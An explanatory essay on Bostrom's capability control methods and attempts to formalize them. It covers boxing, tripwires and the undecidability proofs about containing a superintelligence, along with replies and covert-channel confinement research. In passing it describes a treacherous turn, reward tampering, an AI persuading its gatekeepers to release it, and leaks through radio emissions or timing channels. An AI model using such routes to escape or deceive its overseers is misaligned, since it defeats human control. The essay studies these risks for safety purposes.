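# Bostrom's capability control methods and attempts to formalize them

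## What did Bostrom propose, and what counts as formalizing it?

Capability control means preventing harm from an artificial intelligence by limiting what it can do, regardless of its goals. The best-known account is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which names four methods: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. Bostrom described them in about nine pages, without equations, and doubted that any of them would long contain a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Computer scientists and mathematicians have since tried to turn several of the methods into models, theorems and working programs, which makes it possible to ask what each one guarantees and under what assumptions.

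### The control problem

Bostrom starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal engages an agent to act for them, but the agent has its own interests and information. John Danaher, in a summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a busy house buyer who hires someone to view houses and negotiate a price. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited, and the agent, who will never live in the house, mainly wants the fee.

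Bostrom describes two problems of trust in a project to build a superintelligence. First, the sponsor has to trust the engineers, and Bostrom thinks the usual remedies of background checks, good version control and independent auditors will be enough. Second, the engineers have to be able to trust the superintelligence to act as they intend, and he calls making sure that it does the control problem.

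The control problem differs from ordinary principal-agent problems because the agent may be far smarter than the principal. An employer normally learns whether to trust someone by watching them work and gradually widening their responsibilities. Bostrom rejects that approach for a superintelligence because a system capable of strategic planning could behave well while it is weak and change course once it is strong, which he calls the treacherous turn. The makers need a working control method before the system becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may hold a decisive strategic advantage, his term for enough power to get its way against everyone else.

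Bostrom sorts the methods into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do. Motivation selection shapes what it wants, for instance by writing values into it directly or by giving it only modest goals. A commenter in *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, derived the split from how agents act. An agent acts because it has a goal and has worked out that the action will achieve it, so an overseer can change the goal or interfere with the reasoning. The commenter then added a third option, changing the world so that different actions achieve the same goal. That describes the incentive method and explains why it fits awkwardly on Bostrom's list. Danaher, in the IEET summary, found the incentive category slightly confusing because it seems to overlap with motivation selection. His confusion is reasonable, because an incentive can only work on a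 system that wants something its operators can give or withhold.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, was a forerunner of Bostrom's list. It examined ways to control an oracle, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. These included restricting the channel that carries the answers. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous.

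### Boxing

Boxing confines a system so that it can affect the world only through approved channels. In physical boxing, the builders remove robotic arms and anything else the system could use to manipulate objects. Informational boxing limits messages, most obviously by keeping the system off the internet.

In Bostrom's best example of a communication route that a designer could easily miss, a machine with no transmitter might still produce radio waves by shuffling the electrons in its circuitry in particular patterns. Those waves might reach nearby receivers. A Faraday cage, which is a metal mesh around the machine, closes that route, but Bostrom worries about how many similar routes nobody has thought of yet.

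The people who talk to the system are a second weakness. The box fails if the system persuades or tricks one of them into giving it network access, and Bostrom writes that "human beings are not secure systems." Operators can limit the conversation to a text terminal, or even to single yes-or-no answers, which makes manipulation harder but not impossible. A completely isolated system would be useless, and it would stop being isolated as soon as anyone examined it, because its power consumption, its memory use and the traces it leaves after shutdown all carry information. A system that expected such an inspection could, for example, malfunction in whatever way made its reactivation most likely.

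Bostrom still views physical boxing fairly favorably. He considers it easy to apply, compatible with most other methods, and unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. The drawbacks he identifies are lost usefulness and a false sense of security.

### Incentive methods

An incentive method places a system in an environment where cooperating serves its own goals. Bostrom's example is a charitable foundation that has grown more powerful than its founder. Even if its board ignores the founder's wishes, the foundation obeys the law, because otherwise a court may fine it or close it. This restraint requires a balance of power, since legal and economic penalties do not bind an agent with a decisive strategic advantage.

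In Bostrom's more inventive version, the project itself hands out the rewards. The builders give the system the final goal of receiving "cryptographic reward tokens", which are secret number sequences generated before the system was built that it cannot forge. They store the tokens where they can quickly destroy them if the system tries to seize them. They also give the system a bounded utility function, which caps the number measuring how well its goal is satisfied. The first token supplies 99 percent of the maximum, the second supplies 99 percent of what is left, and so on. Bostrom claims that such a system will always cooperate if it believes that its risk of losing the next token is at least 2 percent if it defects and below 1 percent if it cooperates.

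The arithmetic supports him, but by a narrow margin. If the utility still available to the system is 1, the next token is worth 0.99. A cooperating system receives that token with a probability above 0.99, so it expects more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. A defecting system keeps its token stream with a probability of at most 0.98, so it expects at most 0.98 even if it goes on to collect everything. (This assumes that losing the next token also means losing all the later ones.) If the system believes that cooperating carries a 1.1 percent risk of losing the token, the lower bound for cooperation drops to about 0.979, and cooperating is no longer guaranteed to have the higher expected utility.

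Bostrom's main doubt is about that number. The system may not trust its operators to deliver the reward. They could change their minds, raise the standard, fail to notice good work or become incapacitated, and the combined risk might exceed the risk of seizing the reward mechanism. He adds that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the system's results are in their interest.

Under this heading he also includes anthropic capture, in which a system restrains itself because it believes it may be in a simulation whose makers reward cooperation.

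### Stunting

Stunting limits a system's cognitive abilities, hardware or knowledge. Operators might run it on a slow machine, give it little memory, or restrict it to facts from one field. Bostrom imagines a system that has no sensors and stores only facts about peptide chemistry, and he thinks a superintelligence could still infer a lot from them. The selection of facts is evidence about the state of human science, the instruments chemists use and the societies that built those instruments. The system could also study its own source code and circuits.

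A lightly stunted system may find a way to make itself smarter, while a heavily stunted one is "just another piece of dumb software". The heavily stunted machine is safe, but the larger danger remains because another project can still build a superintelligence a little later. Bostrom still sees a use for stunting during development, when it could slow an intermediate system's gains and let the engineers test it at several levels of ability.

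### Tripwires

A tripwire is a diagnostic test joined to a mechanism that shuts the system down if the test detects danger. The system need not know that the test exists. Bostrom distinguishes monitoring of behavior, of ability, and of content, meaning the system's internal processes. For behavior, he suggests an "Ethernet port of Eden", a socket that looks like an internet connection but leads to a shutdown switch. Ability tests would run at frequent intervals and pause the system if its skills rose too fast or came near a dangerous level. Content monitoring would watch for changes in how the system represents its final values and, more ambitiously, for the moment when it first forms an intention to deceive. He concedes that content monitoring may be impossible in opaque designs, such as some neural networks, and suggests that this may be a reason to avoid such designs. Today's leading systems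 are nonetheless neural networks.

Bostrom values tripwires during development but has little faith in them against a full superintelligence, because nobody could be confident that it would not subvert any test humans devised. He also doubts how people would respond to a triggered tripwire, since even one that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers switch the system back on after a token repair.

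### A temporary measure

Three chapters after the one on control, Bostrom calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure." He says people will have to master motivation selection unless they plan to keep a superintelligence locked up forever. He still argues that even an insecure method is worth having if it combines easily with others, and he wants capability control to restrain a young system while its makers install its final goals.

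*Superintelligence 13* gives another reason for calling capability control temporary. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, so a less careful group can overtake the careful one with an unconstrained system. The note adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained system might do enough useful work to bring about a more stable situation. A later online essay discusses *option control*, or control over the options open to an AI. Ideally, the AI would have no option with a non-trivial chance of leading to takeover, so its motives would no longer matter for preventing takeover. The essay also notes that discussions of alignment often assume such control is not realistically available for a superintelligence.

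Other readers thought Bostrom had made the problem look harder than it is. The reading-group guide quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who found no serious treatment of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes Kevin Kelly, who expected engineers to simply reprogram an AI whose decisions they disliked, as they had always done. Both replies assume that the operators would notice the trouble in time and still be able to act, which is the point in dispute. Kelly's also relies on the record of weak systems, which Bostrom argues is a poor guide to strong ones. *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, accepts that the threat is above zero but holds that it is rational to assume people will solve the control problem. It objects to delaying the benefits of AI out of fear of very improbable outcomes. Agar's argument is about how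 much to worry, and it leaves open which control method would work.

### From a sentence to a proof

Arguments of this kind are hard to settle while the methods exist only in words. A control method can take four forms, in rising order of formality:

1. A verbal proposal describes in ordinary language what to build or prevent. Two engineers can agree with it and build different things.
2. A mathematical model represents the system, its surroundings and their possible interactions in symbols, so that anyone can calculate what follows.
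3. A theorem with stated assumptions proves that a property holds, or cannot hold, in every case the model covers.
4. Running software is code that someone can execute and test.

The steps are ordered by precision, not merit, and a method can skip one. For example, programmers often write safeguards that no theorem covers. Bostrom's token scheme falls between the verbal proposal and the model because it has numbers but defines defecting only as failing to do one's best for the principal.

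The sentence "the system cannot affect the outside world" is a verbal proposal. To model it, let *s* be the state of everything inside the box, *w* the state of everything outside, and *o* the output that the box releases. At each time step, a fixed rule *g* determines the next state of the outside from its present state and the output, so the next *w* equals *g*(*w*, *o*). "Cannot affect" now has an exact meaning: if two runs begin with the same *w* and different *s*, the outside goes through the same states in both.

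It follows that if the output is always the same constant, such as a blank signal, the two runs agree on *w* forever, however clever the contents of the box are. They agree at the start, and if they agree at one step, they agree at the next, because *g* receives the same two inputs in both runs.

The proof is valid, but it relies almost entirely on the assumption that *g* depends only on *w* and *o*. The radio waves in Bostrom's example violate this assumption, as does an engineer who reads the electricity meter. Software could implement the design on a machine with no network connection, and tests could then reveal influences that the model left out, but no finite set of tests would show that none remained.

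Before anyone can prove the sentence about a real machine, they have to define several things:

- the system, and whether it includes the power supply, the cooling and the building
- the outside world, and whether the operators and their notes belong to it
- "affect", which might mean any difference at all or only a large or harmful one
- "cannot", which might mean never or only with a small probability, and against an opponent with which abilities
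- the period covered, which may have to extend past shutdown because of the traces left behind

The sentence itself is also a problem, because a system with no effect on the world would be useless. A practical requirement has to let *o* vary, and the model then supports the weaker theorem that the inside influences the outside only through *o*. The rule *g* includes what a person does after reading *o*, and no one has an equation for that.

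### The agent in the mathematics

A formal account also needs a description of the AI in the box. Most of the mathematics uses an agent that maximizes expected reward. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. To evaluate an action, it multiplies the total reward in each possible future by that future's probability given the action, then adds up the results. It chooses the action with the highest sum.

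Suppose that doing an assigned task earns 1 point for certain, while altering the memory cell that stores the points earns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The expected rewards are 1 and 2, so an agent that maximizes expected reward alters the cell. This is reward tampering, gaining reward by interfering with the process that issues it instead of doing the task. Bostrom's book gives equations for such an agent in the later chapter on giving machines values, where he concludes that our relationship with it is "fundamentally antagonistic". Physical barriers can keep a weak agent away from the memory cell, but a strong agent has a strong incentive to get past them.

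The probabilities come from a world-model, the agent's internal account of how its actions lead to observations and rewards. An agent usually starts with several candidate models, each with a weight, and revises the weights by Bayesian updating. After each observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. For example, if one model predicts a reward after every finished task and another predicts a reward with probability one half, ten rewarded tasks in a row reduce the second model's weight relative to the first by a factor of 1,024.

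Updating does not change the relative weights of models that make the same predictions. For example, "reward follows from finishing the task" and "reward follows from the number in the memory cell" predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the cell, so the agent cannot tell them apart through ordinary experience, however much it collects.

AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, takes these ideas to their limit. It treats every computer program that could be generating its observations as a possible model of the world. A program's starting weight halves with each additional bit of length. AIXI discards programs that contradict what it has observed and picks the action with the highest expected reward according to the rest. No computer can run it, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever produce a given output. Theorists still use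 it as a stand-in for a superintelligence, since it spares them from guessing how intelligent a future machine will be. Bostrom defends such idealizations in his opening chapter as standards for judging the approximations that people can build.

AIXI's equations place the agent outside its environment and connect the two only by actions, observations and rewards. This assumption matters for boxing because it means the agent has no circuits that could give off radio waves and no power cable that anyone could pull.

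## Does computability theory prove that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

The best-known theorem about containing a superintelligence treats the AI as a computer program and does not use rewards or world-models. It considers a guard who must decide, before the program runs, whether running it would harm anyone. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm can decide this correctly in every case, and they concluded that total containment is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society announced the result in a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is valid, but it rules out only an algorithm that is always correct and does not show that a working box is impossible.

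### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states. For every combination of state and symbol under the head, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine stops if it reaches a halting state, and the symbols left on the tape are its output.

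Suppose the tape holds a row of strokes and is otherwise blank. A machine with one working state can add a stroke to the row. It moves right when it reads a stroke, and it writes a stroke and halts when it reads a blank. If a programmer changes the instruction for blanks to "move right", the machine runs forever.

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow by rote with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "by rote" is an informal idea, but nobody has found a counterexample. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox argues from present-day physics that no physical device, however intelligent, can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read a description of any other Turing machine and reproduce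 its behavior on any input. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory were unlimited.

The halting problem is to determine, for any machine *T* and any input *I*, whether *T* eventually stops when it runs on *I*. Running the machine can show that it stops, but however long an observer waits, a machine that is still running might stop later. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only five states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, so an observer who gave up after 47 million steps and concluded that it never stops would be wrong.

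Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program Halt(*T*, *I*) always finishes and correctly determines whether program *T* halts on input *I*. A programmer could then write a program *G* that takes the code of any program *n* as its input and runs Halt(*n*, *n*) to determine whether *n* halts on its own code. *G* then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

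*G* can take its own code as input. If *G* halts on that input, then Halt outputs yes, which makes *G* loop. If *G* loops, then Halt outputs no, which makes *G* halt. Both cases are contradictory, so Halt cannot exist. A yes-no problem is undecidable if no single algorithm gives the correct answer in every case.

Undecidability applies only to infinite families of cases. For one machine and one input, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, and the difficulty is finding out which.

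In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result beyond halting. Under Rice's theorem, a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's outputs for its inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it. One example is the property "outputs 7 on every input". For any program *T* and input *I*, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs *T* on *I*, discards the result and then outputs 7. The new program always outputs 7 if *T* halts on *I*, and never outputs anything otherwise. An algorithm that could recognize programs that always output 7 would therefore solve the halting problem.

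The theorem does not extend to properties of a program's text or construction. For example, one can decide whether a machine has exactly ten states by counting them.

### The proof

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They define two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and "false" if it would not. Control(*R*, *D*) computes Harm, then disables *R* if the result is "true" and lets it run if "false".

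The proof shows that Harm cannot exist:

1. Assume that Harm always finishes and is always right.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that takes a machine *T* and an input *I*. Its first line runs *T* on *I*. Its second line is HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. The first line harms nobody, because a Turing machine only rewrites its own tape. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when it reaches its second line, which happens exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
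4. It follows that Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) returns "true" exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
5. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

To apply this theorem to superintelligence, the authors add an assumption. They say that because the program and the world are arbitrarily complex, *R* must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, *D* must include every input such a machine can process, and the language of *R* must contain the operation HarmHumans(). They infer that the containment problem is incomputable. In support, they quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

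That inference has a gap, because a system able to simulate every program is not necessarily disposed to do in the world what those programs specify. A person with a pencil can trace HaltHarm line by line, write "HarmHumans()" on reaching the second line, and hurt no one. The theorem applies directly to a system that executes any code it receives, including harmful operations, but not automatically to one that can simulate any code and has no way to turn simulated acts into real ones.

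### What "containable" demands

Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise." The strategy must therefore both block every harmful run and permit every harmless one.

Blocking every program is perfectly safe and requires no algorithm to tell harmful programs from harmless ones. It still fails the definition of containment because it blocks harmless programs, such as one that prints a recipe. The theorem rules out only a method that never allows a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. Bostrom did not require such accuracy in his account of boxing, and he listed lost usefulness among its drawbacks.

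The claim became narrower between the preprint and the journal version. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the preprint, has the heading "Containment is incomputable" above the proof, which the journal version changes to "Total containment is incomputable". The journal version also introduces the proof with a different scenario, in which people have already contained the AI perfectly and are testing it to decide whether to let it out. The question is then whether they could verify that it is harmless. That question concerns when to release the AI, and it assumes that containment works.

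The journal version adds that, in practice, people judging whether a machine is harmful would at best face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is true if the judge must always answer yes or no, but a judge who may decline to answer can avoid all harmful errors.

### A checker with three verdicts

Suppose, as in the proof, that HarmHumans() is the only harmful operation. A checker *K* takes a program and its input and works as follows:

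1. It searches the program's code for HarmHumans(). If the operation is absent, the verdict is "safe".
2. If the operation is present, *K* simulates the program for up to 1,000 steps, with HarmHumans() disconnected from the world. If the simulation reaches that operation, the verdict is "unsafe".
3. If the simulation finishes without reaching it, the verdict is "safe".
4. If the simulation is still going after 1,000 steps, the verdict is "don't know".

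The guard runs only the programs that *K* marks "safe".

| Program | Truth | Verdict | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the first ten square numbers and stops | Harmless | Safe | Runs it |
| Counts down from 20, then calls HarmHumans() | Harmful | Unsafe | Refuses |
| Counts to 5,000 and stops, with HarmHumans() in a branch it never enters | Harmless | Don't know | Refuses |
| HaltHarm, with a *T* that loops forever | Harmless | Don't know | Refuses |
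| Looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and calls HarmHumans() if it finds one | Unknown | Don't know | Refuses |

*K* is computable because every stage ends. It is also sound, meaning it never approves a harmful program. An approved program either lacks the harmful operation or has already run to its end in simulation without using it. This assumes that the program behaves the same way each time it runs on the same input. But *K* is incomplete because it rejects the harmless programs in the third and fourth rows. With a limit of 100,000 steps, it would approve the counting program. It would not approve the looping HaltHarm under any step limit, but it might with an additional rule for detecting simple loops.

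*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) presents the prime-number program, which is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. In the paper's simulations, a test that permits any program that has done no harm by the deadline permitted this one at every deadline from ten steps to a million. *K* refuses it because it has not finished running by the deadline.

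Pérez-Acle also proved that adding rules can never make a sound "rulebook" permit every safe program. The theorem covers any finite rulebook that backs each permission with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rulebook is sound and its checking code is *n* bits long, it leaves out some safe program of roughly *n* bits. That program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it and performs the forbidden act if it finds any. A sound rulebook cannot permit such a program, so the search never ends and the program never does anything forbidden.

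Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because anyone who watches one run for long enough will see the violation. The number of steps before the violation is then evidence that the program is unsafe.

How useful a sound checker is depends on who writes the programs. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, 2.2 million random programs rarely caused the problem, which came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. A superintelligence could write such programs on purpose, so their rarity in a random sample offers little reassurance. But it would gain nothing by submitting them to *K*, because *K* remains sound whoever writes the code and would only refuse more programs.

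The weak point of *K* is its first line, because real harm has no instruction with a fixed name. A program that only prints text can cause harm through what its readers do next. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by supposing that someone could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. A three-verdict checker requires a definition of harm as much as a perfect checker does. The definition can be made deliberately broad, but the broader it is, the more the checker will refuse.

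In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states a later impossibility result more carefully. He finds that no algorithm can certify the safe behavior of a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". *K* is infallible and tractable but not complete.

### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied about a month after the journal version appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but disputes its relevance. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works on arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and engineers have even verified operating systems. CSER draws a comparison with mathematics,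 where no procedure settles every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

This reply needs refining, because HaltHarm is also a particular program. It has only two lines, which everyone can read, yet no algorithm can determine for every input whether it will cause harm. It is therefore not enough to consider a single program. Its makers must also have written it so that a proof is possible. CSER makes this point too, noting that programmers can write code that is easier to verify and could in principle design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. It adds that a person with a pencil could also execute any program, but that people choose what to work on for reasons.

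Alfonseca and colleagues had already answered this argument. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. Superintelligent machines would use Turing-complete programming languages (those that can express any computation), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as their input. They thought the machines would need all of this to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

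The point about languages is weak, since CSER's harmless one-line program could be written in the same language. A large range of inputs does not prevent verification either, because that program prints the same line in every state of the world. Their stronger claim is that no system restricted enough to verify could do the work people want from it. That may be right, but it is a claim about engineering, and the proof does not support it. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a potentially great source of risk.

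CSER's suggestion has become harder to adopt since 2021, because many AI agents now consist of a language model joined to a computer, on which they routinely write and run arbitrary programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, adapted the halting argument to such agents. Their agent first requests a run of a harmless program *p*. If *p* finishes, the agent requests a dangerous program *q*. The agent is therefore unsafe on exactly those inputs on which *p* halts, and for a suitable *p* no algorithm can decide for every input whether it halts. The language model always finishes its own calculation, so the undecidability comes from the attached computer.

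Franco and Gershenson conclude that careful analysis cannot decide an agent's safety in general. However, a cautious guard would stop their example, because the request for *q* is visible in the agent's instructions. Recognizing disguised versions of *q* is harder. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave the same way, so a guard who had to recognize them would also need the verdict "don't know" and would have to refuse a lot of ordinary code.

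### Does Rice's theorem cover being contained?

Fox raised a different objection, about what kind of property containment is. He calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if it depends only on what a machine outputs for each input, so that two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Every other trait is syntactic, including traits that depend on running time, memory use or what a machine writes down along the way. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits.

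Fox argues that containment is a syntactic property. By his definition, a contained machine's output must not reveal dangerous information, and its manner of computing must not leak any. Suppose *M* is contained, and a second machine *N* first writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then does exactly what *M* does. The two machines compute the same function, but anyone who watches *N*'s tape can read the secret. Since *M* is contained and *N* is not, Rice's theorem does not apply, and Fox considers it an open question whether containment is decidable. He says the same about intelligence, because he thinks a machine that took a year over every reply would hardly count as intelligent, even if the replies were excellent.

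Fox's definition fits boxing better than one based only on outputs, because a system can also leak information through how it computes, as in Bostrom's example of circuitry that gives off radio waves. But Fox's argument is a weaker objection to the theorem than it seems, because syntactic traits can also be undecidable, as he acknowledges. The trait "has an even number of states and halts on a blank tape" depends on how a machine is built, yet an algorithm for deciding it would solve the halting problem, because a programmer can always add an idle state to make the number even.

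Alfonseca and colleagues proved their main result without Rice's theorem, by reducing the halting problem directly to the harming problem. They cited Rice when they turned to recognizing intelligence. The direct method seems to work on Fox's definition too. A machine can simulate *T* on *I* in a notation that reveals nothing, and write a secret on its tape only if the simulation ends. Provided that the simulation itself leaks nothing, the machine is contained if and only if *T* never halts on *I*.

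Fox expects containment to turn out undecidable anyway. He bases this on role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, talked the gatekeeper into releasing him in three of five games. These results concern persuasion and give no reason to think that an algorithm for recognizing contained machines is impossible.

### Building from parts that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility for arbitrary AIs and propose that engineers instead build AIs from a finite set of components and operations that provably have a desired property. Engineers would combine these only in ways that provably preserve the property, which still allows infinitely many systems. In particular, the researchers want the system to always reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

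An ordinary neural network's calculations always end, because each one uses a fixed number of simple operations. If the network's input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle verify it by running it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and checking each output with a "judge function", a program that labels outputs acceptable or unacceptable. Even a 100-bit input would require about 10³⁰ trials.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to apply the judge while the system runs. Outputs that the judge accepts go through, and the system replaces those it rejects with a harmless dummy output. This filter guarantees acceptable outputs without predicting what the network will do. The guarantee covers only what the judge can recognize, and the researchers admit that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

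The guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop. A language model produces each word in a fixed amount of time, but an agent that keeps feeding the model's output back into it may never stop, so a judge that waits for a final answer may never run. The researchers suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

The article appeared in a journal under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). "Resolve" overstates the result. The researchers acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. Even decidability requires a limit on the inputs. Suppose a program takes one even number above 2, causes harm if that number is not the sum of two primes, and stops. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it is safe on all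 of them again means settling Goldbach's conjecture.

Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely when they work together, so a safety proof for each agent does not establish that the combined system is safe.

Real computers have limited memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle. Franco and Gershenson find that deciding an agent's safety is PSPACE-complete when its context, values and running time are all limited. This makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems this hard.

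Pérez-Acle proved a lower bound on the time needed to check programs that have a time limit. For some programs, a checker that reads code and is always right must run for about as long as the program is allowed to. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction made before the deadline is wrong. In the worst case, therefore, inspecting the code is no faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it.

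### What follows for a physical box

A sandbox of this kind is a form of boxing, and the theorem gives no reason to think it must fail. A box works by cutting the routes from the program to the world, so it does not need a prediction from code such as Harm(*R*, *D*). In the model of a box that releases only a constant signal, the outside stays the same whether or not the program inside would have reached HarmHumans(). The proof even depends on a perfect box in its third step, which requires that running *T* harms nobody. The authors justify this by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world.

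Some later writers have drawn a stronger conclusion. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses the theorem as part of a proof that neither capability control nor motivation selection can achieve complete containment, but defines complete control to include the ability to predict all of an AI's actions. The 2026 article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. However, a box can hold an AI whose behavior is unpredictable.

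None of this shows that a physical box would work. The theorem does not cover a system's escape through radio waves, power cables or guards who decide to let it out. It becomes relevant again when the keepers want to use the system's outputs, because they must then decide which ones to release and which programs to run.

Secrecy is especially difficult to certify from code. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret bit, and proves that no procedure can reliably confirm either obedience or violation in every case. Suppose a program publishes 0 immediately if the bit is 0, but only after a long calculation if the bit is 1. While the calculation runs, an observer cannot know whether the 0 will ever appear. If it never does, the program's output depends on the secret bit, which violates the rule.

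The theorem also does not depend on the system being smarter than its keepers. HaltHarm has two lines, and the machine inside it can be arbitrarily simple. A far more intelligent guard would face the same limit, and if Fox is right about physics, so would a superintelligence that tried to predict every program its keepers might write.

Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs with reasonable confidence, but no proof, that they are safe. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence because machine learning lets systems adapt in ways that are hard to foresee. This worry is sensible, but it is an informal argument separate from the theorem.

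The size of the checker's computer does matter when memory is finite. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about programs using up to *m* bits of memory must use more than *m* − *c* bits, where *c* depends on the length of the checker's code. Keepers whose computer has much less memory than the AI's therefore cannot have a perfect checker. They can still use a checker like *K*, which needs only enough memory to read the program and its input and follow the first 1,000 steps, however much memory the program would use later.

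## Can a box be specified and built so that nothing leaks out?

The builders of a box have to find every route from the program inside to the outside world, though they do not have to predict what the program will do. Computer security researchers began working on this problem in the early 1970s and have produced exact definitions of a leak-free system and a few proofs about real systems. Those proofs cover less than a box for a superintelligence would need.

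### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program. The program needs the customer's data to do its job, but it might secretly pass that data to its owner. Unlike a program doing its job badly, which produces wrong results, a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted a method that would keep any program from leaking, even if some programs stopped working under confinement.

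Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other records that the confined program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels carry the program's intended outputs, such as the bill for its services, whose amount could encode a few bits. Covert channels are routes that were not meant for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the slowdowns.

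Lampson pointed out that noise does not close a covert channel. Suppose the program sends one bit a second through such a channel, and the observer reads each bit correctly only 55 percent of the time. The channel's capacity is 1 − *H*(0.45) bits per signal, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). That comes to about 0.0072 bits a second, or roughly 620 bits a day.

The simplest rule is total isolation, under which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even asking the operating system for a file can leak information. He also required that the program keep no memory from one call to the next. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* includes the same idea in its list of boxing strategies, as periodic resets of the AI's memory.

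For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed masking. The customer decides in advance what the program may put into each channel, such as a fixed bill and a fixed running time, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Masking works only for channels that someone has identified, and Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. He also expected enforcement to take substantial resources. A customer who could tolerate some leakage might instead limit the capacity of the covert channels.

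According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner found in a 1975 comment on Lampson's note that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. One possible remedy was to give each user a virtual clock that depended only on that user's own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can look at a clock on the wall.

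### Noninterference

Lampson's rules describe how to stop leaks without defining mathematically what a leak is. Goguen and Meseguer supplied a definition, which they called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They modeled a computer as a machine with a set of states and a set of users. Users give commands that may change the state, and the state determines what each user sees.

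One group of users, *G*, does not interfere with another, *G*′, if nothing *G* does changes what *G*′ sees. Formally, let *x* be a sequence of commands, each labeled with the user who gave it, and let purge(*x*) be *x* with every command from *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with *G*′ if, for every possible *x*, each member of *G*′ sees the same output after *x* as after purge(*x*).

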